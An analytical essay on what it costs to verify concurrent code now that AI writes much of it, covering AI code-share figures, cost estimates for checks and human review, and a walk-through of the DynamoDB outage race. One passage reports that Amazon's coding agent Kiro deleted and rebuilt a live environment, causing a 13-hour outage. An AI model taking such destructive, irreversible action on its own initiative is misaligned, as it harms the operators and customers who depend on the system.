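Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the amount of checking needed depends more on how much code there is than on how valuable it is.

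OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar percentage for OpenAI in April 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, but his figure includes code that people and AI models wrote together. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. At Snap, AI generates at least 65% of new code, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. By October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the percentage was no longer relevant. Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reports that Google now tracks productivity and quality instead.

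The figures for other companies are lower and less certain. Sonar asked 1,149 developers and managers how much of their code AI had generated or "significantly assisted" in 2025, and the average answer was 42%. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The share also depends on which code people count. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* asks, for example, whether to include scripts that are run once and thrown away.

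Counts of changes avoid some of these problems. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits (saved changes) at about 4% in February. In mid-2026, Amplifying's *Who Owns The Agents*, an index still under development, attributed 3.7 million commits and 455,000 pull requests a week to Claude Code.

None of these sources measures how much of the code is concurrent or distributed, and such code is hard to define. A function that reads a bank balance from a database and writes back a new one may create no threads, but two customers' requests can still interleave inside it. Counting the files that create threads would miss this function. About 2.3% of the bugs in Qu's kernel data were races or deadlocks, but this is only indirect evidence because it is a share of known bugs in one unusually concurrent program, not a share of code.

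### The cost of checking 1,000 components

Because nobody knows the share, it is easier to start from a number of components. The estimate below makes these assumptions:

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent components | 1,000 | a round number |
| AI cost of one check | $57 | the median for 48 systems in *Specula* |
| Human review of one check | 1.5 to 3 hours | 1.5 hours to confirm the two libgomp bugs; 3 hours for Brooker's library |
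| An engineer's working year | 1,600 hours | assumption |
| Cost of an engineer's time | $100 an hour | assumption |

One pass over all the components would then cost about $57,000 in AI use and take 1,500 to 3,000 hours of review. The review would take one or two engineers a year and cost $150,000 to $300,000, roughly three to five times as much as the AI use.

The AI cost could be higher, because a median doesn't reflect how expensive the worst cases are. 1,000 similar components would cost $19,000 at the lowest cost in *Specula* and $168,000 at the highest. Complexity affects the cost more than size does. For one module of CometBFT, software that keeps a blockchain's computers in agreement, the agent took 670 steps to check and repair the formal model, more than four times as many as for any other module in the comparison.

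The review times are less reliable, since each comes from a single case that involved experts. They also cover different work. The libgomp reviewers only had to decide whether two reported bugs were real, while Brooker also had to decide what the library should guarantee, which is the riskiest part to skip. For an unfamiliar system, three hours could easily be too low an estimate.

Proofs would cost more. Inductive Deductive Synthesis averaged $106 for each key-value store of only about 100 lines, so 1,000 programs of that size would cost about $106,000. An expert also needed a few days to write six specifications. If "a few" means three, 1,000 new specifications would take 500 working days.

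### Rechecking after every change

A check applies only to the version of the code that the tools examined. If engineers repeat the whole check after each change, the yearly figures for 1,000 components grow quickly:

| How often each component changes | Checks a year | AI cost | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 1,000 | $57,000 | 1,500–3,000 | 1–2 |
| Monthly | 12,000 | $684,000 | 18,000–36,000 | 11–23 |
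| Weekly (50 times) | 50,000 | $2.85 million | 75,000–150,000 | 47–94 |
| Weekly, but people review one check in ten | 50,000 | $2.85 million | 7,500–15,000 | 5–9 |

If a person reviews every check, human time is the tighter limit. Weekly checks would take $7.5 million to $15 million of engineers' time, compared with $2.85 million for the AI. The two costs would be equal if engineers spent an average of 34 minutes per check. If people review only one check in ten, their average time across all checks falls below 34 minutes, and the AI becomes the larger expense.

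Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers gives 5% of their time to this work, or 80,000 hours a year. If 1,000 components each change once a week, that is just enough to spend 1.5 hours on each change. If agents change every component eight times as often, in line with the growth in Anthropic's code, the company can review only about one check in eight. The AI cost rises to $22.8 million, about a seventh of what the 1,000 engineers cost.

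By a similar calculation, if 2% of all Claude Code pull requests affect concurrent code, checking each of those once would cost about $27 million a year and require 440 to 890 full-time reviewers. At 10%, it would cost $135 million and require 2,200 to 4,400 reviewers. Even the larger sum is about 5% of the $2.5 billion in yearly revenue that Amplifying lists for Claude Code. The industry could probably afford that, but far fewer people can judge an invariant than can write ordinary code.

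Assuming that every check repeats all the work is pessimistic. Most of Specula's cost goes into writing the formal model and adding logging to the program, and a later check could reuse much of both. But *Specula* gives no figure for the cost of an update, and small changes are not always easy to check. When an audience member at BugBash 2026 asked Nada Amin of Harvard and Fernanda Graciolli of the company Midspiral whether a small change to a specification needs only a small change to the proof, they answered "sometimes".

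Reviewing one check in ten is safe only if the company picks the right one to review. A person should look whenever a check finds a violation or an agent changes an invariant. A new feature that no existing invariant covers is harder to catch, because the check passes and nothing prompts anyone to look. Many developers already skip some reviews. LeadDev's *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (2026) reports that only 48% of developers in Sonar's survey said they always check AI-written code before committing it.

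AI can do part of the code review. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also expects human review to slow its own AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

### The DynamoDB outage as a test case

AWS has used formal methods since 2011, longer than almost any other large company, and DynamoDB was one of the first services its engineers specified. The October 2025 outage is therefore a useful test of how well that experience protects a company.

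In the software that failed, a Planner produced numbered plans of DynamoDB's network addresses, and three Enactors applied them. The table lays out the sequence of events from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* like a model checker's counterexample. For simplicity, it includes only one new plan, although the real Planner produced many.

| Step | Event | Plan in force afterwards |
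|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor 1 checks that plan 1 is newer than the plan in force, then gets delayed | 0 |
| 2 | The Planner publishes plan 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Enactor 2 checks plan 2 | 0 |
| 4 | Enactor 2 applies plan 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Enactor 1 applies plan 1 | 1 |
| 6 | Enactor 2 cleans up old plans and deletes plan 1 | none, so DynamoDB has no addresses |

Each update was a transaction, so two Enactors could not leave an address record half old and half new. But the check in step 1 was outside the transaction. If the transaction had compared the plan numbers when it wrote, it would have rejected step 5, just as the lease design uses fencing tokens to reject a late write.

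Deleting the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan. The three Enactors ran in separate data-centre zones so that the service could survive the loss of a zone, but all three depended on the same damaged state.

The counterexample is only six steps long, so a model checker would find this race easily if the formal model treated the check and the write as separate actions and included the clean-up. But those details are much easier to include after the outage than before it.

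Gabriela Moreira, who works on the specification language Quint, said at BugBash 2026 that this software had failed to conform to a specification written in prose, which a model checker can't search. AWS has not said in its account whether anyone had also modelled the design formally, so we can't tell from the outage whether model checking missed the race or nobody tried it.

The race also caused only the first part of the 14.5-hour disruption. About 80% of that time came after the database had recovered.

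During those hours, the main trouble was with leases. The software that manages Amazon's rental servers holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes, using DynamoDB. The leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable, and renewing them all at once when it came back created the backlog in which tasks kept timing out. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Engineers restored the leases by 5:28, but by then the system that sends network settings to new servers had a backlog. Load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, began using servers before their settings arrived. The health checks alternately failed and passed, which repeatedly took working capacity out of service.

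AWS's long experience with formal methods did not protect every part of DynamoDB, let alone the whole company. The outage is not evidence against the earlier specification of DynamoDB's replication. Copies of data in other regions fell behind during the outage but had caught up by 2:32. Formal methods could help only where somebody had decided to use them, and software that updates address records may have seemed less dangerous than software that stores customers' data.

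AWS's list of major outages has seven entries between August 2019 and October 2025. We can't tell from this how well formal methods work, because the list does not show which components engineers had modelled or how many outages formal methods prevented. After the DynamoDB outage, AWS planned to fix the race, add further protection against wrong plans, limit load and create a new set of recovery tests, but its planned remedies did not include a formal model.

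### What more money would not cover

With unlimited money and reviewers, a company could check all its concurrent components after every change and still have outages.

Liveness gets little attention. Only 0.9% of the invariants in *Specula* concern it. A deadlock check is not enough, because it misses systems that stay busy without making progress, as Amazon's lease managers did.

Overload is harder still because it depends on quantities. Each renewal may follow the protocol correctly, and the system fails only when there are too many to finish before the timeout. Simulations like those AWS now uses can estimate how many renewals the system can handle, but only if engineers know how quickly the real system works under load.

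A correct program can still fail because of how it is configured or operated. LeadDev recounts reports that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to delete and rebuild an entire live environment to fix a problem, causing a 13-hour outage of an AWS cost-tracking service. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. A proof about the service's code would not have prevented the outage, because the fault was that the agent had permission to delete the environment. Engineers can verify permission rules, but only if they treat those rules as part of the system.

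A formal model represents services run by other teams or companies only through assumptions about how they behave. AWS's support site was designed to keep working if the system that supplies account information failed. During the October outage, that system returned invalid answers instead of failing outright, and the site used them to block legitimate customers. A model checker would have explored this case only if somebody had listed invalid answers as a possible failure in the model.

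Some requirements become clear only after a failure. Redshift, an AWS database for analysing data, used a login function in Northern Virginia to look up groups of users. When Virginia went down, some customers in every region could not log in for about an hour and a half. Presumably nobody had written down that a customer in Europe must be able to log in when Virginia is down, though this requirement is easy to check once it is written.

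### How widely to verify

A check is worth its cost if

p × L > c + w × h

where p is the probability that it prevents a failure, L is the loss from that failure, c is the AI cost, w is the hourly cost of a reviewer and h is the number of hours. With the lower figures above, the right side is $207. If a failure would cost $1 million, a 0.02% chance of preventing it is enough. If it would cost $500, the chance has to be at least 41%. People who disagree about how widely to verify mostly disagree about how far the right side will fall, and about how much code has a large L.

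Martin Kleppmann and Leo de Moura, who created Lean and works at AWS, expect verification to spread widely. Kleppmann argues that for most software, the expected loss from bugs has been smaller than the cost of proving them absent, so nearly everyone rationally skipped the proof. If AI makes proofs cheap, they would become worthwhile for a large amount of code at once.

In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), Lorica and de Moura discuss a verified software stack, in which each layer comes with proofs. These proofs are more useful when they fit together across layers. For example, Brooker's proofs assume that DynamoDB handles two simultaneous writes in a certain way. If DynamoDB came with a proof of that behaviour, Brooker's proofs would no longer need to assume it, and a program built on the lease library could rely on the library in the same way. Burns and colleagues recommend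 research on AI models that generate code and proofs together.

AI has reduced c much faster than h, which weakens this position. Somebody must still decide what each program should do, and the estimate suggests that this time is already the larger cost. For much code, L may also be too small to justify even a cheap check. Christian Kästner, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told LeadDev that much of the extra code AI produces is disposable, such as internal dashboards and one-off scripts that nobody would otherwise have written.

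Brooker would concentrate on low-level components that other software depends on, such as databases, schedulers and lock libraries, and would not set the same standard for most business logic. If a lock library has a race, every program that uses it may fail in ways its own developers can't explain, so one careful specification protects many programs. Engineers can also usually state the requirements for such components exactly, and the components probably change less often than the applications built on them, so they need less rechecking.

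A verified component doesn't protect a program that misuses it. Brooker designed the library to reduce this risk. For example, it rejects invalid settings, and its main check is meant to make the time limit obvious to the programmer. But a bank's developers can still read a balance before they take the lock. The DynamoDB outage suggests that it can also be hard to know which components are critical. The address software was low-level and shared, so it fit Brooker's rule, but somebody would still have had to identify it as critical.

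The third position is to write less concurrent code. The simplest way is to let one thread handle requests one at a time. Two withdrawals of three steps each then have two possible orders instead of 20, and neither lets both customers spend the same money. Adaptive, which runs a trading platform, keeps its business logic in single-threaded programs, so its engineers can review and test that logic without thinking about threads.

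This design still involves concurrency, but it moves the difficult code into one shared component. Adaptive needs several machines to keep identical copies of the data, and it built Aeron Cluster, a version of Raft, to do this. Aeron Cluster needs the kind of verification Brooker recommends, and it is one of the libraries in which Antithesis found bugs.

An article in ACM Queue describes a similar division in Temporal, a platform for running long tasks. A programmer writes the steps, and Temporal makes sure they finish even if machines fail. The programmer must still specify what happens when a step fails. If an agent marks "charge the card" as safe to repeat when it is not, Temporal may charge the customer twice.

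Joseph Hellerstein, a computer scientist at Berkeley and AWS, wants to change how people write distributed programs. A database can already spread one query over thousands of machines without its user having to handle failures or message order. Hydro, a Rust framework, is meant to bring this approach to distributed programs in general (Software Engineering Daily, 2026).

Hellerstein's research builds on a distinction between programs that only add to their conclusions and programs that may have to withdraw them. Suppose a program collects reports about which threads are waiting for which. Once it has reports that A is waiting for B and B for A, it has found a deadlock, and no later report can change that. Another program might look for unused data to delete. A delayed message may show that the data are still in use, so this program must wait until it has received the messages from every machine.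 Programs of the first kind, called monotonic, need no coordination between machines. The order of messages can't change their final result, so there are no bad interleavings to search for.

With a framework that recognises monotonic code, people could check only the rest. But Peter Alvaro of the University of California, Santa Cruz, who has also worked on this approach, said at BugBash 2026 that it can be hard to know when such a computation has finished, and that few people enjoy programming this way. The style may not be a problem for coding agents, but they have been trained on far less Hydro code than ordinary Rust, and Burns and colleagues note that AI models do worse where training data are scarce.

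Removing concurrency can also remove something the system needs, such as fault tolerance. With a single Enactor, the DynamoDB race could not have happened, but a failure in its zone would have stopped all address updates. AWS ran three for that reason. Keeping the concurrency and moving the check inside the transaction would have been better in this case.

These positions overlap more than they conflict. Hellerstein chose AWS partly for its use of formal methods, according to *Schema Evolution, Career Edition*. Given how much human time each change now takes, reviewers' time is probably best spent as Brooker proposes, by verifying the shared components thoroughly and keeping application code as simple and single-threaded as performance allows. Wider verification becomes realistic if the human time for each change falls sharply. At five minutes a change, weekly checks of 1,000 components would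 need fewer than three full-time reviewers instead of 47 to 94.

### Evidence that could settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a record of serious failures across many companies, listing the component where each one began, whether engineers had modelled that component, and whether the cause was a race, an overload, a wrong setting or something else. If most of the damage starts in a few shared components, Brooker is right to concentrate there. If it is spread across ordinary applications, the case for verifying nearly everything is stronger. If overload and wrong settings cause most of it, companies should spend more on recovery tests and less on proofs. AWS's public reports are a start, but they cover only one company's largest outages and don't show which components its engineers had modelled.

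Companies could also measure how much human time each change takes after the first check, including the time spent deciding whether old invariants still apply. They would also need to plant some mistakes in the specifications to see whether quicker reviews miss them, because cutting reviews to five minutes is no use if reviewers do it by approving everything.

To test whether it is better to avoid concurrency, researchers could have the same coding agents do the same tasks once with ordinary multithreaded Rust, once with single-threaded cores and once with Hydro. They would measure the number of races, hours of review and loss of speed in each version. The tasks should include both writing new programs and changing existing ones, because an agent asked to make a single-threaded program faster may well add threads.
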